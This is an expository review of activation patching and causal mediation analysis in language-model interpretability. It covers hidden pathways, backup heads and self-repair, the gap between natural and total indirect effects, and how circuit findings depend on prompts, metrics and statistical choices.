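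They also measured divergence in language models using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to match another set. They compared patched vectors with natural ones, and used the distance between two sets of natural vectors as a baseline. The distance exceeded the baseline for all three methods they tried: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing a vector with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a learned subspace. They did not measure ordinary patching of whole heads this way. They stress that divergence by itself does not make a method's conclusions wrong.

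Divergence, where a patch creates activations that no prompt would produce, is harmless if it does not affect later computation. For example, if a patch adds an extra part v to the activation h, and the next weight matrix W maps v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh and the next step gives the same result. Divergence can also be harmless when only the sign of a number affects the output. A patch might combine a small positive value with other numbers that normally accompany a large one, but the output would be the same. However, a change that has no effect on the final output may still alter intermediate steps, so it could invalidate a claim about those steps.

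Divergence is harmful when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. In their example, a small network has three units whose values cannot be negative. It assigns an input to class A if the values have a positive sum, and otherwise to class B. Natural inputs from class A activate only the first or second unit, and those from class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class-B vector gives the units the values 0, 0 and 0.5. The network now outputs A, as the experimenter hoped, but only because of the third unit, which no natural input activates.

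The side effects may appear only when the context changes. In an extended version of the same network, the patched state produces the answer A when a context signal is below 0.75, but a third class, C, when the signal is above that. Without the patch, no context signal below 1 would produce C, and an experimenter who tested only weak signals would miss this difference. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far patched states diverge and testing the patch in different contexts.

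As a partial remedy, they change how researchers train subspaces. For each patch, they average natural vectors that have the combination of properties the patched vector is supposed to have. If h(new) is the patched vector and h(nat) is that average, the training adds the penalty

L = ½ ‖h(new) − h(nat)‖² − ½ cos(h(new), h(nat))

which is smaller when the two vectors are close and point the same way. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty reduced divergence without reducing the accuracy of the patches. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way. Subspaces trained this way also worked better on classes outside the training set.

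The penalty lowers the risk of hidden pathways but cannot rule them out, and it also discourages harmless divergence. It can only be used when the intervention has parameters to train, and patching a given head or neuron involves none.

### Mediators that are slices of a vector

A mediator such as blood pressure exists whether or not anyone studies it, but a network's activation vector can be divided into directions in infinitely many ways, and the indirect effects depend on which directions the analyst chooses. In the two-coordinate example, the NIEs are 0 and 0 for the coordinates but 2 and −2 for the diagonals. The same layer therefore appears to transmit nothing when described by its coordinates, and to contain two strong mediators that cancel out when described by its diagonals.

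Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their toy network, where rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction take the role of the correct one. They argue that real networks have meaningful boundaries because attention heads and MLPs perform different functions. They also argue that strong mediators are unlikely to cancel almost exactly in layer after layer. These are reasonable grounds for preferring one description, but they are judgements about plausibility rather than results of the patching.

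Neurons and heads are less arbitrary because they are parts of the program, but they may not match the concepts that researchers care about. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that the usual test of whether a network implements a proposed algorithm assumes that each variable in the algorithm has its own separate activations, which may not be true of real networks. Some concepts may also need more than one direction. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. The full residual stream after a layer is a strict bottleneck that avoids these difficulties, but it is too coarse to explain much. Mueller sees no reason to expect equally strict bottlenecks among neurons, heads or autoencoder features.

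### Outcomes longer than one word

Most of the experiments described so far measure the probability of the next word. When a model writes a longer text, each word it produces becomes part of its input, so an early change can alter everything that follows.

Vig and colleagues scored short continuations such as "was screaming" by the geometric mean of their token probabilities. If these were 0.2 and 0.05, the score would be 0.1. The experimenter supplies the continuation, so the model scores each token after the same earlier ones, even if it would have generated different ones. This keeps the outcome well defined, but it leaves out any effect that passes through the words the model would have generated.

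A patch's entire effect on later text can pass through a word the model has already written. Suppose a patch raises the chance that a model writes "he" instead of "she" from 10% to 30%. Suppose also that "his" appears in the next sentence with a probability of 80% after "he" and 10% after "she", and that the patch has no other influence on it. The probability of "his" then rises from 17% to 31%. If the experimenter had fixed the pronoun, the probability of "his" would not have changed. The written pronoun is a mediator, so researchers have to decide whether to let it vary.

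When researchers measure a patch's effect on generated text, the result depends on how the model chooses words. If the model always picks the highest-scoring word, a tiny shift in scores can change the text when two words are nearly tied, while a much larger shift elsewhere changes nothing. If the model picks words at random, the text may differ between runs even without a patch, so researchers need to use the same random numbers in each run or average over many texts.

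The mediator is also harder to match once the treatment and baseline runs have produced different words. The tenth word may be a verb in one run and a noun in the other, so the component's value at that position under the treatment is no longer the obvious replacement for its value under the baseline. Patching only the prompt avoids this mismatch, but it leaves out what the component contributes while the model generates text.

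## Why can a component's indirect effect misstate its role?

An experimenter can measure a component's indirect effect correctly and still misjudge what the component does. A component may seem irrelevant because another one does the same job. It may strongly affect an important later component but leave the output unchanged. Its effect may also depend on what the rest of the network is processing, in which case its natural indirect effect (NIE) and total indirect effect (TIE) can be very different.

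### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller argues that experiments on one component at a time will miss redundant causes, and illustrates this with Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle. Both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Similarly, two neurons might each push a later neuron close to its maximum, so that removing either one changes little.

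Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. This is a case of preemption, because Billy's throw has no effect but would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed.

Activation patching can give different results depending on which run is patched. In a simple model of overdetermination, two components both carry a signal under the treatment and neither does under the baseline. The outcome is 1 if at least one of them carries the signal, and 0 otherwise. Copying one component's treated value into the baseline run raises the outcome from 0 to 1, so its natural indirect effect (NIE) is 1. Returning that component to its baseline value in the treated run leaves the outcome at 1 because the other component still carries the signal, so its total indirect effect (TIE) is 0.

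In preemption, a backup carries the signal only if the treatment is present and the primary component is inactive. The primary again has an NIE of 1 and a TIE of 0. The backup is inactive in both unmodified runs, so its NIE and TIE are both 0, the same as for an irrelevant component. An experimenter can find the backup only by disabling the primary first.

Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component's share can be measured. Preemption, however, was already known from the work on sentences about Mary and John.

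### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. To check whether they had missed any copies of the name movers, they disabled all three by replacing their outputs with averages. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching with the name movers disabled, they found other heads raising the score of the correct name. They labelled the eight heads with the largest direct effects as backups, though only four closely resembled name movers.

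In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

The same thing happens in larger models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's direct effect on the score of the model's top answer, and how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because replacing a layer removes its direct contribution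 and might also disrupt later layers.

The difference came from changes in later layers. In one example, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest when a middle layer was replaced, restoring about 70% of the lost score. They occurred even though DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups result from dropout because the network has to cope with missing parts.

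*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. On a million tokens of the text used to train Pythia-1B, many heads showed partial self-repair. The amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

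Layer normalisation can partly compensate for a removed head even when no other component takes over its role. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the network divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they stress that the figure is rough.

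Another source of apparent repair is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a word's score and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head also removes this subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. Calling this repair is misleading, because the head's net contribution was already 0.3x. The ablation measures that contribution correctly, and the direct effect of x overstates the head's importance.

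Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is only a moderate problem for finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important component still stands out after losing much of its apparent effect. The problem is more serious for components near the cut-off and for those whose removal is fully compensated for.

### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most compensating components respond to the primary signal all the time, and that ablation only reveals this. On their account, the word "backup" is misleading because it suggests a part that starts working when another fails. They studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect.

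Instead of removing these neurons' signal, they varied its strength, λ. At λ = 1 the neurons keep their normal values, at λ = −1 they take their values from the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 they are halfway between. If E is a later unit's contribution to the right verdict, the proposed law is

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is a constant and γ is the unit's fixed response to the signal. Suppose own = 0.3 and γ = −0.3. The unit contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.3 when the signal is gone. An ablation study would report a dormant backup that had switched on, although the unit followed the same rule throughout.

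Of the 81 later units the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes.

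These results do not fully resolve Rushing and Nanda's doubt that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the 52 negative slopes are weak evidence of how common such units are in general. The straight line also stops fitting once the signal goes beyond full reversal. The tests cover two narrow tasks, whereas Rushing and Nanda saw the irregular behaviour on ordinary text.

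### The hiker and the boulder

Counterfactual dependence is not transitive: if C depends on B and B depends on A, C does not necessarily depend on A. Mueller shows this with an example that also comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive. But the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive, since the hiker would have lived if it had never moved.

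In mediation terms, the boulder is the treatment, ducking is the mediator and survival is the outcome, coded 1 for alive and 0 for dead. The natural direct effect (NDE) is the effect of the boulder on a hiker who does not duck, which is 0 − 1 = −1. The TIE is the effect of ducking when the boulder is coming, which is 1 − 0 = 1. The total effect is their sum, −1 + 1 = 0. The NIE is also 0, because ducking makes no difference to survival when there is no boulder.

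Mueller cites a result from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that transitivity is guaranteed if A can bring about every value of B and B is on every causal path from A to C. The boulder example fails the second condition because the boulder can also hit the hiker directly. A typical neuron probably fails both, since it is only one of many influences on any later neuron and can affect the output through many other paths.

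This is a problem for finding circuits, because most methods keep a component only if its effect on the output is large enough. They can therefore leave out components that explain how another part of the circuit arises. In Mueller's case study, the inputs to the succession feature in Pythia-70M, described earlier, appeared only when the feature's own strength was the outcome being measured. Besides the features for numbers and sequences, these inputs included a second chain for punctuation. Its first-layer features responded to all commas, those in the next layer to commas within lists of numbers, and those in the layer after that to both the commas and the items of such lists.

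The usual procedure omits relevant features in this case, but the reason is unclear. The number features might have opposing effects on the output that cancel, as in the boulder example, or their effects might be too small to pass the cut-off. In either case, Mueller advises researchers to read each connection in a circuit as a claim about those two components only, and to include some components that have no measurable effect on the output. To keep the circuit small enough to understand, Mueller suggests using varied texts and favouring features that explain many of them.

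In *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) try to avoid the problem by looking for whole paths instead of single connections. They test the connections in GPT-2 small one at a time, deleting each one only if the model's top prediction stays the same. They then look for paths that survive in texts requiring a certain skill but not in altered versions of those texts. Their score measures how often a path survives rather than the size of its effect. The deletion step is also vulnerable to redundancy. If either of two connections is enough to preserve the prediction, the procedure deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other.

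### Why the rest of the network matters

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain several of these failures with the interaction (INT), the gap between the TIE and the NIE. (In their experiments, noising measures the TIE, which their paper calls the "NIE", and denoising measures the NIE.)

A component's indirect effect can misstate its role because the residual stream also carries information around the component. Patching changes what the component adds to the stream but not what bypasses it. Later layers process the sum of the two, and if they respond to it nonlinearly, the effect of changing one part depends on the value of the other.

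Let z' be the value of the stream under the baseline, and let Ψ(z) be the outcome when the stream has the value z. Switching to the treatment changes the component's output by δM and the bypass by δB. The four outcomes used in mediation analysis are then four values of the same function, and

INT = Ψ(z' + δM + δB) − Ψ(z' + δM) − Ψ(z' + δB) + Ψ(z')

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for a smooth function, this equals

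INT = δMᵀ H δB

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four values of the stream. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × (the largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

Suppose the stream has one coordinate, with Ψ(z) = z², z' = 0, δM = 1 and δB = 3. The four outcomes give 16 − 1 − 9 + 0 = 6. The second derivative of z² is 2, and 1 × 2 × 3 is also 6.

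The interaction is therefore large only if the change of prompt shifts both the component and the bypass, and the later layers respond nonlinearly to these shifts. If the two prompts are nearly the same, both shifts are small and so is the interaction. This fits the nearly additive effects that Vig and colleagues found in 2020, when they changed only one pronoun.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by NIE and by TIE to see how much the choice of effect matters. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the later-year task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

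| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Singular or plural subject | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | As in the 2020 study | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year | First year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
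| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | First year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The correlations are mostly lower when the prompts differ more, which is consistent with the bound. But they probably make the practical problem look worse than it is, because a rank correlation gives every head the same weight, and most heads have effects so close to zero that their order means little.

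The disagreement among the important heads is a better guide, and it is large. The next table gives results for GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of indirect-object sentences, in units of the logit difference. Ranks are out of 144 heads, and head 9.9 is L9H9 in the paper's notation.

| Head | Group | NIE | INT | TIE | Rank by NIE | Rank by TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
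| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 writes the correct name to the output, so copying its output into a sentence with unrelated names has a large effect, and the head ranks first by NIE. In the original sentence, the rest of the network makes up for most of its loss, so its TIE is only about a ninth as large. For head 9.6, the rest of the network more than compensates, and removing the head slightly improves the model's performance. A researcher who used only noising, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe as the default, would conclude that head 9.6, a name mover, harms performance.

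The induction and S-inhibition heads show the opposite pattern. They indicate which name is repeated, so that the name movers attend to the other one. The altered sentence contains neither of the original names, so directing attention more accurately can't help the model choose between them. A researcher who used only denoising would still find three of the four S-inhibition heads, which are in the top ten by NIE, but would miss most of the heads that supply them with information. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 by TIE, but only one of them does by NIE.

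### Groups of components

Interactions also arise between components that an experimenter patches together. The later-year task in GPT-2 small gives an example with two MLPs. Replacing the output of MLP1 with its average over prompts whose first year ends in 01 lowers the outcome by 0.374, and doing the same to MLP2 lowers it by 0.517. If their effects simply added up, replacing both would lower the outcome by 0.891. The actual drop is 1.107. The difference is their cross-interaction:

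1.107 = 0.374 + 0.517 + 0.216

Each MLP partly makes up for the loss of the other, so each matters more once the other is gone. (These are ablation effects because of the averages, but using each prompt's own counterpart gives a similar cross-interaction, 0.194.)

Redundancy makes a component's INT negative, because the component has less effect when the rest of the network is working normally than when it isn't. But it makes the cross-interaction between two components positive, because removing both does more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

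For three components, the joint effect is the sum of three separate effects, three cross-interactions between pairs, and one cross-interaction among all three. For n components, the sum has 2ⁿ − 1 terms. The separate effects of individual heads are therefore not enough to predict a group's joint effect.

For this reason, replacing the outputs of a circuit's heads can lower the logit difference more than replacing those of every head in the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit with their values from sentences with unrelated names, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68, and the drop was also smaller in 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs.

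The 118 heads outside the circuit explain the result. Replacing only those heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help when the circuit is intact. When the circuit's 26 heads have already been replaced, replacing the other 118 raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52. No single number describes what the 118 heads contribute, because even the sign of their effect depends on the state of the 26 circuit heads.

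### AND, OR and other structures

Heimersheim and Nanda use two kinds of structure to explain why noising and denoising can give different results. In an OR structure, either of two parts is enough to produce the behaviour, and in an AND structure both are necessary. Their example of OR is backup heads, and their example of AND is a later head that depends on an earlier one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third structure, ADDER, and both methods can find its parts.

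The table shows what patching one part reveals in some idealised structures where the outcome is 1 under the treatment and 0 under the baseline.

| Structure | NIE | TIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts that each add half of the outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either of two parts is enough (OR) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both parts are necessary (AND) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Primary part with a dormant backup: the primary | 1 | 0 | −1 |
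| Primary part with a dormant backup: the backup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any two of three parts are enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In real networks, the sign of INT doesn't always identify the structure. In GPT-2 small, the induction heads and the negative name movers both have a positive INT. The induction heads fit the AND pattern, since their signals reach the name movers through the S-inhibition heads and removing either group makes the other less useful. The negative name movers also depend on the S-inhibition heads, but their effect is harmful. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled S-inhibition head 8.6, the damage done by negative name mover 10.7 fell from 1.25 to 0.62. They had to patch pairs of heads to tell the two cases apart.

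### What researchers can do about it

The remedy that needs the least computation is to report both the NIE and the TIE, which takes one more run per component and covers both the OR and the AND structures. Mueller recommends, more generally, removing a component where it is active and inserting its active value where it is not. The last two rows of the table show where this approach fails. If any two of three parts are enough, removing one from the treated run changes nothing, and neither does adding one to the baseline run. All three parts therefore score zero on every measure, even though together they determine the outcome.

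Finding such parts requires testing groups of components, but there are too many groups to test them all. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million subsets, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Larger models have thousands of heads and far more neurons. As a compromise, Mueller suggests the greedy search that Vig and colleagues used, which adds one component at a time. It handles partial redundancy fairly well, but it can fail on an AND structure because the first part shows no effect until the second is present.

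Gong and colleagues make the search manageable by starting from a known group of heads. They ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the known group, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. For the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that are not name movers, this takes 284 runs per prompt. The change in a head's effect on the scores is exactly the sum of all its interactions with the known group, whether they involve two heads or more, so they don't have to measure each interaction separately.

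With the three name movers as the known group, the method ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. With other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method's figure dropped to about 40%, so it responds to which heads are missing and not just to the amount of damage. However, Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups in the same way, by disabling the name movers and seeing which heads became important, so the method should be expected to find them. It also requires someone to have found the primary group first.

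Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend using the interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it. A value near zero means the component has much the same effect whichever prompt the rest of the network is processing. A large negative value suggests compensation, and a large positive value suggests that the component depends on others. Either is a good reason to test the component together with others.

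The interaction is less useful for identifying which components are involved. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers all have a negative INT, as expected if they were redundant with the name movers. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled the name movers, three of those four heads had about the same effect as before. Another backup, head 10.2, had an INT of only −0.07, yet its TIE rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 had an INT of almost zero, but went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

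## How much do the results depend on prompts, metrics and methods?

Two researchers who patch the same network on the same task can get different lists of important components because each has to choose how to alter the prompt, which score to compute from the output, and how to combine many small effects into one result. Since 2023, several groups have varied these choices to see how much the results change.

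### Noise or another word

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of facts. They corrupted the subject either with noise, as Meng and colleagues had done, or by replacing it with another subject, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They then restored five MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak hardly stood out with replacement, whichever outcome they measured. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave sharper results than noise.

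The results also depended on how the outcome was measured. With replacement, the effects at the subject's last token, summed over layers, were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times in logit difference. Restoring several layers at once also strengthened the pattern. With noise and the probability measure, as in the original study, restoring five layers together gave a peak 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects.

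In the sentences about Mary and John, head 0.10 helps the model notice the repeated name, but under noise it appeared to do harm. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal workings as well as removing information. The name movers usually put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, but with noise they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a name replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

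Probability has a different weakness because it can't fall below zero. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the average probability of the original answer dropped to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average across heads, which put the lower cut-off at −0.027. They therefore missed negative name mover 11.10, which scored −0.022, but detected it when they used the logit difference.

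Even the choice of which word to corrupt changed the results. Corrupting the repeated name revealed at most one of the three name movers, while corrupting the two earlier names revealed all three in almost every version of the experiment. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several words, replacing them with other words instead of adding noise, and measuring the logit difference.

### One circuit, many scores

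Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when they replace everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices involved in such a test, including what value to use as the replacement, which word positions to replace, and whether to replace a component's whole output or single connections. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices.

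They then rescored the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%. Replacing connections instead of whole outputs raised the score substantially. Taking values from one altered sentence instead of an average lowered it, as did replacing values at every word position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit had a median score well above 100%, which means the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the whole model did.

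The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives their circuit a much higher score.

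Miller and colleagues found scores of tens of thousands of per cent on individual prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced most of these extreme scores to division by a total effect close to zero. On such prompts, the absolute gap between the circuit and the model tended to be small.

A harder problem is that the correct circuit can depend on the test. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. The circuit needs this connection if the test replaces its value with zero, which destroys the position information, but not if the test uses the value from another text, where the positions are the same. Three automated search methods looked flawed when scored against the circuit that includes the connection and perfect when scored against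 the one that omits it.

### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether a search would find the same circuit with slightly different data. They used three tasks (identifying indirect objects, subject–verb agreement and predicting a later year) and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B). For each, they drew 100 bootstrap samples, which are sets of prompts drawn at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. They used each sample to search for a circuit with gradient-based estimates, and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

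| What changed | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The order of the rows is odd, because new prompts also differ by chance and so should change the circuit at least as much as resampling the old ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than to sampling noise, but this does not explain the second row. The set-ups may also have differed in some other way. The last row covers fewer tasks, because they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts.

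Some of the instability comes from the effects themselves, which vary from prompt to prompt. When researchers patched every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With attribution patching, which approximates these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Changing the search settings altered the results more. On the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the procedure produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections. The circuits were about equally good, disagreeing with the model on 19% and 20% of prompts, but they shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. On the indirect-object task, one pair of circuits shared a single connection, an overlap of 0.071. This is weaker evidence that the settings matter, because both circuits disagreed with the model on more than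 two thirds of prompts and so explained little of its behavior.

Better estimates can remove some of this variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher modified integrated gradients to weight each gradient by how far the component's value moves at that step. Circuits found from separate sets of 1,000 prompts then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

However, a circuit can be stable across prompts without being specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. A median of 88.6% of the heads and MLP blocks in a single prompt's circuit also belonged to the circuit for the whole task, compared with 3.9% for circuits of neurons. But the stable circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks for every task, and with one of the two search methods, removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm as removing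 the task's own. Circuits also differed more between methods than between tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for one method's circuits for two different tasks.

### What an average hides

Suppose a head raises the score of whichever name comes first in the sentence. In 50 of 100 prompts, the correct name comes first, and the head's natural indirect effect (NIE) is +0.8. In the other 50, it is −0.6. The average is +0.1, the same as for a head that has an NIE of +0.1 on every prompt.

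A confidence interval doesn't show the difference. The standard deviation is 0.7, so with 100 prompts the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.24. With 1,000 prompts it narrows to about 0.06 to 0.14, which looks like firm evidence of a small positive effect, even though no single prompt has such an effect. The sign of the average also depends on the mix of prompts. If the correct name came first in only 40% of them, the average would be −0.04.

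Such reversals occur in practice. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) estimated effects on ten samples of the same data. In GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, 9.1% of connections had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. Wu, Tonin and Cevher designed a patch on one agreement prompt to favour plural verbs, but it favoured singular verbs on another prompt.

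Their explanation is that different sentence templates use different parts of the network. For agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. This is hard to reconcile with the overlap of 0.799 for paraphrases, unless those paraphrases stayed closer to the original sentences.

A circuit averaged over several mechanisms can still score well. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 and 0.70 on the two tasks. Nearly all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it combined two mechanisms rather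 than being a new shared one.

Rai and colleagues then compared variants of single tasks, such as active and passive sentences. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. Some parts carry over between very different prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes words related to cities when the task is to name a capital, whether the prompt gives examples or an instruction.

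### Tests against chance

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns three requirements for an ideal circuit into significance tests. The circuit should outperform the full model as often as the full model outperforms it. Once the circuit is removed, the rest of the model should do no better on prompts that the full model finds easy than on other prompts. Every connection in the circuit should matter more than most connections on a random path added to it, with a correction for testing many connections at once. Two circuits built into networks by hand passed all three tests. The indirect-object and later-year circuits passed none, though neither resembled a random part of the model.

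These tests are still rough. Nikankin and colleagues used bootstrap intervals to discard unreliable connections, but they divided the standard deviation of the resampled averages, which is already the standard error, by the square root of the number of resamples. With ten resamples, their intervals are about a third of the proper width, and more resampling would shrink them further without any new data. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists methods for testing thousands of neurons at once as something statisticians could still contribute.

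Some patching results change little when more prompts are used. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) doubled its samples from 50 to 100 pairs of prompts and compared the largest effects. Of 119 tests, 5 showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 6.

### The researcher's freedom

In psychology, some researchers seem to have adjusted their analyses until they got a result. A patching study gives researchers at least as much freedom to do this. Miller and colleagues list options for six choices, which allow 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 384 combinations, though some make little sense. The researcher also picks the prompts, the outcome and the cut-off. Someone who preferred a circuit without head 11.10 could have got one by measuring probability, which is common practice.

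Patching studies are easier to check than psychology experiments. A psychologist who doubts a finding has to recruit new participants, whereas anyone with an open model's weights can rerun a patching study on the same network and change one setting at a time, as Miller and colleagues did with the indirect-object circuit. Trying other settings takes only computing time, so there is little excuse for reporting just one.

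Unlimited reruns also make it easy to try many analyses and publish only one. They reduce only sampling error. Another thousand prompts from one template give no evidence about other templates, and more runs of one trained network give no evidence about a network trained from a different random start.

### What a patching study should state

Epidemiologists have the AGReMA checklist for reporting mediation studies. Mueller and colleagues observed in 2024 that most studies of neural networks evaluated their results in ad hoc ways and called for common standards.

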